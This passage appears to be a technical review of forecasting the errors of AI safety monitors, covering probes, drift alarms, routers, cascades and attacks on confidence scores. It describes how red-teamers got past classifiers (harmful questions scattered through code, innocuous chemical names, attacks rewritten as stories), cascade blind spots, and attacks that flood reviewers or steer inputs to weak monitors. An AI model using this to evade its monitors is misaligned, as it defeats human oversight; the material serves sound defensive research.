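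Many harmful items that a guard misses have scores like those of harmless items. Suppose a guard gives both a harmless message and a cleverly worded harmful one a 1% chance of being unsafe. A forecaster that uses only this number must rate both verdicts as likely correct, because most items with such a low score are harmless. The only change it can make to safe verdicts is to flip those above some score, which has the same effect as lowering the guard's threshold for blocking. A probe on the guard's internal state can use differences between the two messages that the final score doesn't reflect.

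Beaver was an exception, because its score alone caught 70% of its misses on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 81% for its internal state. Beaver blocked very few harmless items, so many of its misses probably lay just below a threshold that was too lenient for the operator's policy. An operator could catch those misses by lowering the threshold, without using a forecaster.

The researchers also built a version that used counts of words and short letter sequences from the prompt and response. It caught between 7% and 56% of the misses, at least 21 percentage points fewer than the internal-state probes in every case. This version still used the guard's verdict, because the researchers trained separate models for safe and unsafe verdicts, so it is not a pre-run forecast. A forecaster with only the text would have less information. But word counts capture a text crudely, and a fine-tuned language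 model might capture more.

### Watching for drift

Forecasts can become unreliable when traffic changes, such as when the monitor starts checking a new chatbot or when new topics or forms of misuse appear. Liu and colleagues found that guard models perform better on some language models' responses than on others'.

Sandoval and Topcu use their probes to watch for such changes without new labels. If the probes' forecasts are calibrated, their average over all safe verdicts estimates the share of those verdicts that are misses. An alarm tracks how often the forecast chance of error exceeds 5% and how often it exceeds 50%, separately for safe and unsafe verdicts. It goes off when any of these rates stays above its usual level for long enough.

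To test the alarm, the researchers excluded ten categories of harm, such as fraud and disinformation, from the probes' training data. They then mixed one category at a time into traffic for Llama Guard 3, raising its share steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The items came from an existing dataset, and nobody chose or changed them to mislead the guard or the probes, though the paper calls these "attacks".

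The alarm went off in all 100 runs, when the new category's share had reached a median of 11.5%. By then, about 420 items from that category would have arrived. It also gave a false alarm in 14 of 90 runs without a new category. A simpler alarm, which compared the guard's own scores with their usual distribution, also detected all 100 changes, slightly later but with no false alarms. The probes are therefore more useful for correcting verdicts than for detecting changes in traffic.

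After an alarm, the operator labels 300 items, retrains the probes and tests them on another 300. The repair counts as successful if the shares of harmful items caught and harmless items blocked are no more than 5 percentage points worse than before the change. The operator can label more items and try again up to three times. Of 100 repairs, 79 succeeded, 64 of them at the first attempt.

In 35 of the 79 successful repairs, the new probes caught no more harmful items than the old ones, and the median gain was 1.4 percentage points. Many of these differences could be noise, because with only 300 test items the measured share of harmful items caught had a standard error of 3 to 7 points. Allowing the operator to label every available item raised the number of successful repairs only to 87, and labelling more than 300 items usually made no difference.

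If retraining the probes fails, the last resort is to retrain the guard. In one case, retraining the guard with 480 labelled items raised the share of harmful items it caught by 6.3 percentage points, but also raised the share of harmless items it blocked from 4.7% to 7.5%. New probes on the retrained guard reduced that share to about 3%. However, on a larger test set, the original guard with new probes also met the standard, so retraining the guard may have been unnecessary.

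In another experiment, several new categories arrived one after another, and after each repair the alarm used the changed traffic as its new baseline. In two of the five sequences, the last new category did not trigger the alarm. Nobody labels traffic unless the alarm goes off, so the operator cannot tell whether the new category is causing misses.

### Forecasts from a moderator's output

Many companies use language models through another company's service, which returns only the model's answer and perhaps some token probabilities. Bachar and colleagues built a forecaster for this situation. The monitors in their study are general-purpose models that judge whether a text or video belongs to a category such as hate or violence. The researchers excluded specialized guards such as Llama Guard because their harm categories did not match the study's.

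A model answers with one digit, which stands for yes, no, too little evidence or unclear policy. The forecaster uses the probability of the chosen answer, the gap between the two most likely answers, and the entropy of the probabilities (−Σ p × log₂ p), which rises as the probabilities become more even. It also uses the model's stated confidence and whether the answer was one of the two inconclusive ones. An operator can act on inconclusive answers directly, for instance by sending items with too little evidence to a senior reviewer and unclear-policy cases to the people who write the rules.

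Let f_i be the list of these features for item i, and let z_i be 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The forecaster is a ridge regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b that minimize

(1/N) × Σ (z_i − w · f_i − b)² + λ × ‖w‖².

The last term penalizes large weights because several features measure nearly the same thing, and the regression could otherwise give them large weights that cancel out in the training data but not elsewhere. A further step turns the result into a probability of being right. Reasoning before answering made the models more confident without making their confidence more accurate, so the reported results use direct answers.

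The text dataset has 1,680 English texts, each judged for several categories. The video dataset has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The table compares the AUROC of the combined forecaster with that of the best single signal from the token probabilities.

| Model | Text, single signal | Text, combined | Video, single signal | Video, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
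| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.900 | 0.921 | 0.743 | 0.738 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | – | 0.748 | 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | – | – | 0.708 | 0.707 |

On text, the combined forecaster was better for all seven models, though the difference for GPT-4o was negligible. On video, it was better for three models and worse for six. Most of the video differences are too small to support firm conclusions, because the test contained only 45 errors per model and the training set about 800 items. Token probabilities alone predicted errors well for several models on text, unlike the scores of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. The moderators tested here were general-purpose models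 applying a policy from a prompt, and the results do not separate misses from other errors.

### Checking the cost rule

Bachar and colleagues also report large savings. For GPT-4o mini on text, they give a cost of $38 with the combined forecaster, compared with $132 for the best single signal and $127 for trusting every verdict. These figures depend on a formula that counts the benefit of review twice. If c_e is the cost of an undetected error and c_r the cost of a review, the formula is

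C = c_e × (errors trusted) + (c_r − c_e) × (errors reviewed) + c_r × (right verdicts reviewed).

The first term adds c_e for every error the system fails to catch. The second subtracts c_e for every error a reviewer catches, so moving an error from trusted to reviewed lowers the result by c_e twice. A total cost should omit the subtraction, while a cost measured relative to trusting everything should omit the addition.

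If 100 verdicts each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, as in the paper, then trusting them all costs 50 on average and reviewing them all costs 64. Trusting them is therefore better, but the printed formula gives a cost of only 14 for reviewing them all.

The formula therefore recommends too many reviews. For a verdict with probability p of being wrong, it puts the cost of trusting at p × c_e and the cost of reviewing at c_r − p × c_e. Trusting is cheaper when

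p ≤ c_r / (2 × c_e) = 0.32,

so the operator would trust a verdict only if its chance of being right is at least 0.68. Under Chow's rule, which compares p with c_r / c_e, a chance of 0.36 is enough. In practice, the researchers tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.70 on a validation set and found that the best ones were near 0.5. They had also removed many right verdicts from the training data to balance it, which can shift the forecasts away from the true probabilities.

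The reported costs appear to include the extra credit. Trusting every verdict costs $127 for 150 errors, or about $0.85 each, which makes a review cost about $0.54. With the combined forecaster, the system sent 148 items to review, which alone would cost about $80, more than twice the reported total. Removing the credit raises that total to about $123, only slightly less than the cost of trusting every verdict, and raises the total for the best single signal to about $219. The combined forecaster still wastes far fewer reviews than the single signal, but nearly all of its apparent saving over no review disappears. A threshold based on Chow's rule might save more.

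A table showing how the results vary with review cost has another problem. With a fixed threshold, the formula can only give a higher cost when reviews become more expensive, but the relative cost for GPT-4o mini falls from 78 to 38 as the ratio of review cost to error cost rises from 0.4 to 0.64, then climbs to 178 at 0.9. The AUROCs are better evidence of what the forecaster can do because they do not depend on the cost formula.

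### Calibrated probes that rank poorly

Probes have also forecast the errors of language-model judges, which choose the better of two answers to a question. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on judges that reason before they decide. Each probe was trained on 4,000 labelled verdicts and took the judge's internal state at the last token as input. To make the forecast probabilities accurate, training minimized the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

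The probes were well calibrated on new questions from the training datasets. On questions with an objectively correct answer, the probes' calibration error ranged from 0.018 to 0.075 for six of the judges, compared with 0.074 to 0.213 for the judges' stated confidence. Measuring agreement among ten sampled verdicts was usually less well calibrated than using the probe and took about ten times as much computation.

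On JudgeBench, a separate and harder set of questions, the probes were still better calibrated than stated confidence for all six of these judges, but they were poor at finding errors, with AUROCs from 0.524 to 0.712 across seven judges. For the judge based on Llama 70B, the calibration error was 0.145 with stated confidence and 0.077 with the probe, while the AUROC was 0.58 with both. An operator who switched to the probe would get better-calibrated probabilities but would catch hardly any more errors by reviewing the verdicts with the lowest scores.

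The probes underestimated the judges' accuracy on RewardBench, apparently because the probes were trained on harder questions with a higher error rate. The judges were right on 86% of RewardBench questions on average. A fine-tuned version of the Llama 70B judge was right on 94%, and its probe had a calibration error of 0.140, compared with 0.078 for stated confidence. A forecaster trained on difficult safety benchmarks could similarly overestimate the error rate on everyday chat and send far too many correct verdicts to reviewers.

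### Missed people in images

Like safety monitors, camera systems that detect pedestrians give no warning when they miss something. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a forecaster to recognize images in which the detector YOLOv8 misses at least one person. Two small networks turn the internal features of YOLOv8 and of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, into lists of 64 numbers, and the forecaster measures the angle between the lists. Training makes the angle small when the detector finds everyone and large when it misses someone.

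On ordinary photographs the forecaster had an AUROC of 0.929. Three novelty checks on the detector's features scored between 0.525 and 0.543, barely better than guessing, because the detector mostly failed on images that were not unusual. With a threshold set to reject 5% of the images the detector had handled correctly, the forecaster accepted images in which the detector found 84.5% of the people, compared with 64.3% in all images. The 84.5% excludes people in the rejected images, which another system or a person would have to check.

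One of the forecasters compared comes close to a pre-run forecast because it used only DINO's features and did not need the detector to run. It raised the share of people found in accepted images to 69.1%, so most of the full method's improvement depended on the detector's own features. The full method has to run both large models, which the researchers say adds significant delay.

The forecaster was less useful on drawings, paintings, tattoos and other unfamiliar kinds of image. It still ranked these images fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.803, but the threshold from ordinary photographs let through many in which the detector had missed people. The detector found only 34.2% of the people in accepted images, up from 29.1% without the forecaster. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, which its results contradict. Zimmermann and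 colleagues did not test images designed to fool both the detector and DINO, and they warn that such images could evade the forecaster.

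## Choosing which monitor to run

A forecast can help decide whether to run a weaker monitor or a stronger one that uses more compute on a particular input. Knowing that the weaker monitor will probably be wrong isn't enough, because the stronger one may be wrong too.

### Comparing expected costs

Suppose a miss costs 20, running the strong monitor costs 1, and running the cheap one costs nothing. On one message, the cheap monitor has an 8% chance of a miss and the strong one a 2% chance. Leaving false alarms aside, the expected costs are

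cheap monitor: 0.08 × 20 = 1.6

strong monitor: 0.02 × 20 + 1 = 1.4.

The strong monitor is the better choice because its expected cost is 0.2 lower. If its chance of a miss were 4%, its expected cost would be 1.8, and the operator should use the cheap monitor even though the strong one is half as likely to miss. With these costs, the strong monitor is worth running only when it lowers the chance of a miss by more than 1/20, or 5 percentage points. Chow's rule is the special case in which the alternative is a reviewer who is always right.

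The harm from a miss also depends on the subject. *RADE* (2026) recommends that a safety-aware router account for the severity of a failure as well as the predicted quality of the answer. If the harm from a miss on a question about pathogens is set at 2,000, the strong monitor is worth running when it lowers the chance of a miss by just 0.05 percentage points. Few forecasters could detect such a small difference, so an operator would probably do better to send every question on that subject to the strong monitor.

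### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a rule to make this choice. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, describe it for any number of "agents", which can be models or people. Let r(x) be the agent that the rule picks for input x, and let c_j(x, y) be the cost of giving x to agent j when the true label is y. That cost is the loss from agent j's verdict plus any fee for consulting the agent. The deferral loss is

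L = Σ_j c_j(x, y) × 1[r(x) = j],

where the last factor is 1 for the chosen agent and 0 for the others. The loss is therefore just the cost of whichever agent the rule chose. In the example, it averages 1.6 if the rule picks the cheap monitor and 1.4 if it picks the strong one.

In 2018, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced a method that trains the cheap model and the deferral rule together. The cheap model can then specialize in the inputs it will keep and do worse on those that another agent handles better. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag published the first such method with a proof of consistency, a property explained below. Joint training changes the cheap model, so an operator who has already tested a monitor would have to test it again. Two-stage training changes only the rule and leaves the agents as they are. It requires labelled inputs and every agent's verdict on each of them, including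 the strong monitor's verdicts on easy messages that it would normally never be run on.

The deferral loss is hard to minimize directly. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and a small adjustment to the rule usually leaves its choice, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Researchers instead minimize a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. The rule gives each agent a score, converts the scores into shares p_j that add up to one, and picks the agent with the largest share. One of the surrogate losses that Montreuil and colleagues consider is

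S = −Σ_j τ_j × ln p_j,

where τ_j is the total cost of all the agents except j. If the other agents are expensive, τ_j is large and training pushes up the share of agent j. For the two monitors in the example, the average surrogate loss is

−1.4 × ln p_cheap − 1.6 × ln p_strong,

which is lowest when p_strong = 1.6 / 3.0, or about 53%. The rule then picks the strong monitor, which is the right choice.

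A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the deferral loss. Without this property, even unlimited data and perfect training could produce a rule that sends inputs to the wrong agents. The basic guarantee assumes that the rule can be any function, and later proofs extend it to more limited families of rules. Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the 2020 method can still perform poorly on some data when the family is limited. Consistency also doesn't guarantee good choices on inputs from a new population, or on inputs that an attacker has altered to make the rule pick the wrong agent.

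### Routers

A router forecasts how well a model will handle a request, so that an operator can choose a model before running it. The simplest kind estimates the chance that a weak, inexpensive model will do well enough. Requests that score above a threshold go to the weak model, and the rest go to a strong one. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) reports that commercial services already use safety to choose which proprietary or open model answers a request.

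An operator can set the threshold using a sample of expected traffic. If the operator can afford to send 20% of requests to the strong model, they score the sample and choose the threshold that 20% of the scores fall below. This controls spending but not risk. If harder requests arrive and half of them score below the threshold, the bill for the strong model rises by a factor of 2.5. If new requests score high but the weak model fails on them, the bill doesn't change and the operator gets no warning.

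A useful router also has to do better than always using one well-chosen model. Bhatti and Vaddina tested this with 44 language models and 393 requests from HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests. They trained their router on some categories of request and tested it on others. The table shows how often the chosen model produced harmful output for each pool size.

| Method | 2 models | 3 models | 5 models | 44 models |
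|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on training data | 23.0% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 8.2% |
| Best single model, chosen on test data | 18.7% | 12.8% | 6.5% | 0.0% |

Compared with the model an operator could have chosen in advance, the router reduced harm by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points on average. The median difference was zero because, in 82 to 91% of cases, the router sent every test request to the model the operator would have picked. The router did worse than a model chosen using the test data, but an operator could not make that choice in advance.

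These routers choose the model that answers a request, but the same method can choose a monitor. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents RouteGuard, a system with five small guards for different kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks and physical violence. Its router reads a conversation and selects which of the guards should check it. The router can also choose a "null route", in which case the system labels the conversation safe without running any guard.

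On familiar data, the largest version of RouteGuard told safe from unsafe conversations with 89.2% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for a single guard the same size as its router. On data from two unfamiliar sources, its accuracy was 87.1%, against 84.8% for the best single guard tested there, though its F1 score for unsafe content was only 0.2 points higher. This router doesn't save computation, because it has 8 billion parameters and each specialist guard has 0.6 billion. It also does much of the monitoring itself, since choosing the null route amounts to judging the conversation safe.

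### Routing between a small and a large guard

In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a router to choose between Llama Guard 3 1B and the more accurate Llama Guard 3 8B. They labelled a training input as hard only if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right. If both are wrong, running the large guard costs more without correcting the error, and if only the large guard is wrong, running it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

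On one test set, the small guard had an F1 score of 0.670 and the large one 0.705. A perfect router would have reached 0.810 while sending only 5.1% of inputs to the large guard. It would beat the large guard because it would keep the small guard's verdict wherever that verdict was right. This is an upper limit that requires the true labels, since knowing whether the small guard's verdict is right amounts to knowing the correct verdict.

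The trained router fell well short of this limit. Its F1 score for identifying hard inputs averaged 0.50 across six test sets. A simple rule that used the large guard whenever the small one's confidence was below about 89% scored 0.35. After temperature scaling, the rule's score dropped to 0.17, probably because lower confidence scores sent many more inputs to the large guard. Moving the threshold would have restored the original score, since scaling did not change how the verdicts ranked by confidence.

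SafeRoute reads the small guard's final internal state, so it can't predict that guard's reliability before the guard runs. When Lee and colleagues instead gave the router features from a separate text encoder, it severely overfitted its training data. Embedding-based assessors had a similar problem on unfamiliar questions. Adding the large guard's internal state improved accuracy but made the system slower than running the large guard on every input.

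### Two ways to run a cascade

In a cascade, the cheap monitor runs on every input and its score decides whether the strong one runs as well. If the cheap monitor costs c₁ per input, the strong one costs c₂, and a share q of inputs goes on to the strong one, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂.

A cascade takes less time than the strong monitor alone when q < 1 − c₁/c₂, where q is the fraction of cases it escalates and c₁ and c₂ are the times the weak and strong monitors take per case. *CT0* (2026) applies this formula to a cybersecurity model that can either answer after one reading or write out a longer answer. The quick answer takes 6% as long as the longer one on one task and 10% on another, so a cascade saves time if it escalates fewer than 94% of cases on the first task and 90% on the second.

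The cascade saves time, but it did worse than the better mode alone when one mode was much better than the other. It scored 14.2 points lower than the quick mode at detecting refusals, where the quick mode was nearly perfect, and 8.3 points lower than the slow mode on a task where the slow mode was nearly perfect.

Operators can escalate inputs with uncertain scores or inputs with suspicious ones. Suppose a low-compute monitor estimates the chance that each message is harmful. A cascade that escalates uncertain scores might pass everything below 10%, block everything above 90% and send the rest to the strong monitor. A cascade that escalates suspicious scores would send everything above 10% to the strong monitor, including a message with a score of 99%.

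Escalating uncertain scores saves more computation and works well if the lightweight monitor's very low and very high scores are reliable. Escalating suspicious scores gives the operator a second opinion before blocking anyone. The lightweight monitor can then raise many false alarms without annoying users, so the operator can set its threshold low and catch more harmful messages. This usually takes little extra computation, because few ordinary messages have very high scores. Under either method, a harmful message that scores below 10% passes without further checks.

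### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons escalates exchanges that receive suspicious scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an older version that used separate classifiers to check users' requests and the model's replies. Attackers got past it by scattering a harmful question through computer code, or by having the model use harmless names for dangerous chemicals. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the request together with the reply so far. It was harder to fool but required 50% more computation.

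They then built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model, which cost about a third as much as the larger one, ran on every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the larger model. By the cost formula, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10, or about 43% of the cost of running the larger model on all traffic. The smaller model accounts for 77% of the cascade's cost.

The final version replaces the smaller model with a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that the system protects. Claude already computes these activations as it writes, so the probe adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the compute overhead falls from 43% to roughly 5.5%. This agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

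The classifier's score doesn't replace the probe's. For an escalated exchange, the system computes

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score,

where both scores are logits, so positive values indicate harm. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3, and the exchange still looks harmful although the classifier rated it harmless. Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. On red-teamers' exchanges, the probe's scores were less closely correlated with the classifier's than the scores of two separate language-model classifiers were with each other.

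The table compares the four systems. Anthropic paid red-teamers to attack the systems by trying to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as high-risk if it got more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
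| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system clearly saves a lot of computation. Its refusal rate is also low, though slightly higher than the earlier cascade's. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so if the probe blocked everything it now escalates, it would refuse about 110 times as many exchanges.

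The evidence on security is weaker. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions in the required detail. But if the final system were only as secure as the earlier cascade, the expected number of high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts would be 1.7, and red-teamers would find one or none about half the time. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most of the forbidden questions) for the earlier cascade, though this took automated tools and considerable effort.

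### The Gemini probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade treats a probe's score as uncertain if it falls between two thresholds. In that case, a separate run of a Gemini model, prompted to act as a monitor, gives the verdict. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in its public Gemini products.

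To set the thresholds, the researchers gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because harmful requests are rare, this weighting still counts a single miss as worse than a single false alarm. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a miss is about 1,000 times as bad.

They then sorted a set of labelled prompts by probe score and started with the Gemini monitor judging all of them. They gradually moved prompts to the probe from the low end, which it passes, and the high end, which it blocks. At each step, they chose the end that added the least error per Gemini run saved. The two ends don't affect each other, so this procedure finds the best pair of thresholds for each number of Gemini runs. The band of scores left to Gemini is often not centred on the probe's usual threshold.

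The table compares the probe chosen for the cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as the monitor on its own.

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
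| Misses, attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error, all tests | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as the Gemini monitor and does better on some of these tests. A cascade of the two had a lower weighted error than Gemini alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of prompts were sent to Gemini. Sending more raised it again, because Gemini's verdicts then replaced correct ones from the probe. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for the saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

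Miss rates are also high despite the low weighted errors. The probe missed 42.5% of the attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. The cascade can correct such a miss only if the probe was uncertain, because attacks that the probe confidently passes never reach Gemini.

### Nested polynomial probes

A cascade can also consist of a single probe with several levels. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with a linear probe and add terms that capture how activations occur together. With one extra level, the score is

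s = w₀ + w · z + Σ_r λ_r × (u_r · z)²,

where z is the average activation over the prompt, and training sets w₀, w, λ_r and u_r. Further levels use third, fourth and fifth powers. The system converts the score after each level into a probability of harm. It stops if this probability is close to 0 or 1, and otherwise computes the next level. The researchers train one level at a time and keep the earlier ones fixed, so that each partial score works as a monitor in its own right.

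In their tests, the cascade was often about as accurate as the full set of levels while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe. But the full set was not much better than the linear probe. On the WildGuardMix test set, it raised the F1 score by 0.04 to 1.35 points across the four language models tested. For Gemma 3 27B, the score rose from 88.0 to 88.9. The same linear probe had scored 97.8 on prompts held out from the training set, so changing the data affected the score far more than adding levels did.

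Adding levels saves the compute that a second language model would need, but every level uses the same activations, so more terms may not help if a disguised request produces activations that look harmless. A separate model, like the one in Anthropic's cascade, makes partly different mistakes.

### The blind spot

The first stage of a cascade limits what the whole system can detect. Suppose 100 exchanges are harmful and the first stage confidently passes 10 of them, so the second stage never checks those 10. If the second stage catches 95% of the other 90, the system detects 85.5% of the harmful exchanges. Even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 90%.

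Let b be the share of harmful inputs that the first stage confidently passes, and d the share of the remaining harmful inputs that the system catches. Then

detection = (1 − b) × d ≤ 1 − b.

Raising d from 95% to 99% in this example would catch 3.6 more harmful exchanges. Halving the blind spot, from 10 exchanges to 5, would catch 4.75 more with d still at 95%. The operator can halve it by lowering the escalation threshold, but only if the missed exchanges score just below it. To escalate exchanges that the first stage rates as clearly harmless, the operator would have to lower the threshold so far that nearly all traffic would go to the second stage.

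The size of the blind spot is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, an operator needs about 300 harmful examples, and the first stage must not confidently pass any of them. The examples also have to resemble the harmful inputs the monitor will receive. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their earlier cascade so that its first stage flagged the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, which shows that the blind spot was small for known attacks.

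*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how large the blind spot can become with unfamiliar attacks. The paper's cascade, GuardChain, starts with a filter for suspicious phrases, followed by a classifier based mainly on word frequencies. If the classifier's score is between 0.35 and 0.65, the input goes to a small language model, Mamba-130M, for the final classification. On familiar kinds of attack, the classifier alone had an F1 score of 0.968. The full cascade scored only 0.911, mostly because of mistakes by the phrase filter.

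The researchers then trained the classifier on four collections of prompts and tested it on 3,196 attacks from five others. The filter and the classifier together called 2,307 of these attacks harmless. Escalating the uncertain scores to Mamba recovered 397 of them, which raised detection from 28% to 40%. Mamba alone caught 97.5% of the attacks, so nearly all of the 1,910 that got through must have passed without reaching it. (The comparison may favour Mamba, because the researchers seem to have used one trained copy in all their tests, and its training data may have included some of the supposedly unfamiliar collections.)

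Escalating a wider band of scores helped somewhat. When Majhi and colleagues escalated only scores between 0.45 and 0.55, the F1 score on the unfamiliar attacks was 0.478, compared with 0.573 for the wider band. But the classifier was confidently wrong about most of the attacks it missed, since many of their words had never appeared in its training data. Running Mamba on every request would have cost $6.80 per million requests, compared with $3.58 for the cascade, but it would have missed about 80 of the test attacks instead of 1,910.

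## Measured attacks on forecasters

The attacks that got past GuardChain came from existing collections, and nobody had tailored them to that cascade. Several research teams have attacked forecasts directly, by choosing inputs that make a confidence score, deferral rule or router go wrong. Many of these experiments used images, but the ones closest to safety monitoring attacked routers for language models.

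### Three aims

To get a harmful message through, an attacker needs the monitor to miss it and the forecaster to rate the monitor's verdict as reliable. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) calls this an attack on a system's integrity, because the system accepts an input that a person should have inspected.

An attacker can also try to make correct verdicts look doubtful, to overload reviewers or the strong monitor. Suppose reviewers can check 100 messages a day and the forecaster normally flags 80. An attacker then sends 400 harmless messages that the forecaster also flags. If the reviewers pick at random from the 480, a real miss in the queue has a 21% chance of being checked. The attacker's messages break no rule, so the operator has little reason to block the account.

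When a forecast chooses which of several monitors to run, an attacker can also try to steer an input to the weakest one, and a strong monitor doesn't help if it never runs. The motive can also be money, as in Montreuil and colleagues' example of a specialist who is paid per case and has a partner steer cases to them.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their aim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the system, including its internal numbers. In a black-box attack, the attacker might see only the system's answers, or have only a similar system to practise on.

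### Corrupting confidence while accuracy stays the same

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* that an attacker can make a classifier's confidence unreliable without changing any of its answers. They attacked five classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Slight changes to each image raised the classifier's confidence if its answer was wrong and lowered it if the answer was right. The attack kept only changes that left the answer unchanged, so accuracy stayed the same and monitoring it would not have revealed the attack.

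An attacker can corrupt the confidence ranking with smaller changes than it takes to cause an error, because two images can swap places in the ranking without either crossing the boundary between two answers. Suppose a two-class classifier gives one wrong answer with 65% confidence and one right answer with 70%. Moving the first to 68% and the second to 67% ranks the wrong answer higher, though neither is close to the 50% at which the answer would change. The attack can also partly succeed, since every swapped pair damages the ranking, while an attempt to cause an error achieves nothing if it stops short of the boundary.

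The table shows the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) for two of the classifiers. EfficientNetB0 classified 77.7% of the images correctly and ResNet50 76.0%, with or without the attack. Galil and El-Yaniv did not test the largest change in the white-box setting for these results.

| Largest change, as a share of the brightness range | EfficientNetB0, white-box | EfficientNetB0, black-box | ResNet50, white-box | ResNet50, black-box |
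|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 0.05% | 0.292 | 0.079 | 0.269 | 0.142 |
| 0.5% | 0.553 | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.437 |
| 5% | – | 0.301 | – | 0.457 |

For a classifier with error rate r, the worst possible ordering puts every error ahead of every right answer and has an AURC of

r − r × ln r.

The worst possible AURC for EfficientNetB0 is 0.558, so the white-box attack with a 0.5% change did nearly as much damage to its ranking as any attack could. Almost all of the classifier's answers were wrong on the 20% of images where it was most confident after the attack. A random ordering would have had an AURC of about 0.22, so an operator would have done much better to ignore the confidence scores.

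The black-box attacker saw only the classifier's answer to each image and practised on ten other ResNet50 networks. This practice probably explains why the attack worked best against ResNet50. With a 0.5% change, ResNet50's AURC rose to 0.437, while the AURCs of the four classifiers with other designs ended between 0.185 and 0.237.

Some of these changes are too small to save in ordinary image files, which typically store brightness in steps of about 0.4% of the range. A change of 0.05% would disappear when the file was saved, so an attacker would have to alter the classifier's input directly. The larger changes would survive saving.

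Averaging several networks gave some protection. Under the white-box attack with a 0.05% change, a group of ten ResNet50 networks had an AURC of 0.134, half that of a single network. With a 0.5% change, the group's AURC was 0.511, hardly better than the single network's 0.555.

Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide which images to reject. In one version, which accepts 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images, the error rate on accepted images rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all images, and accepting every one of those would have produced an error rate of 8.30%, so the rejection output was catching almost none of the errors. This attack targeted the classifier's ordinary confidence. Attacking the rejection output directly raised the error rate slightly less, to 7.72%.

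The attacker needs the true answer for each image to know whether to raise or lower the confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv see this as a weakness for large-scale attacks. It is less of an obstacle when attacking a safety monitor, since people who write harmful requests usually know that the requests are harmful.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training is a standard defence against inputs altered to cause errors. The developer alters training inputs in the same way and trains the classifier to answer them correctly. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one classifier trained this way, a version of EfficientNetB0. Under the white-box attack with a 0.05% change, its AURC was 0.145, compared with 0.292 for the ordinary version. With a 0.5% change, its AURC was 0.570, slightly worse than the ordinary version's. They concluded that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection.

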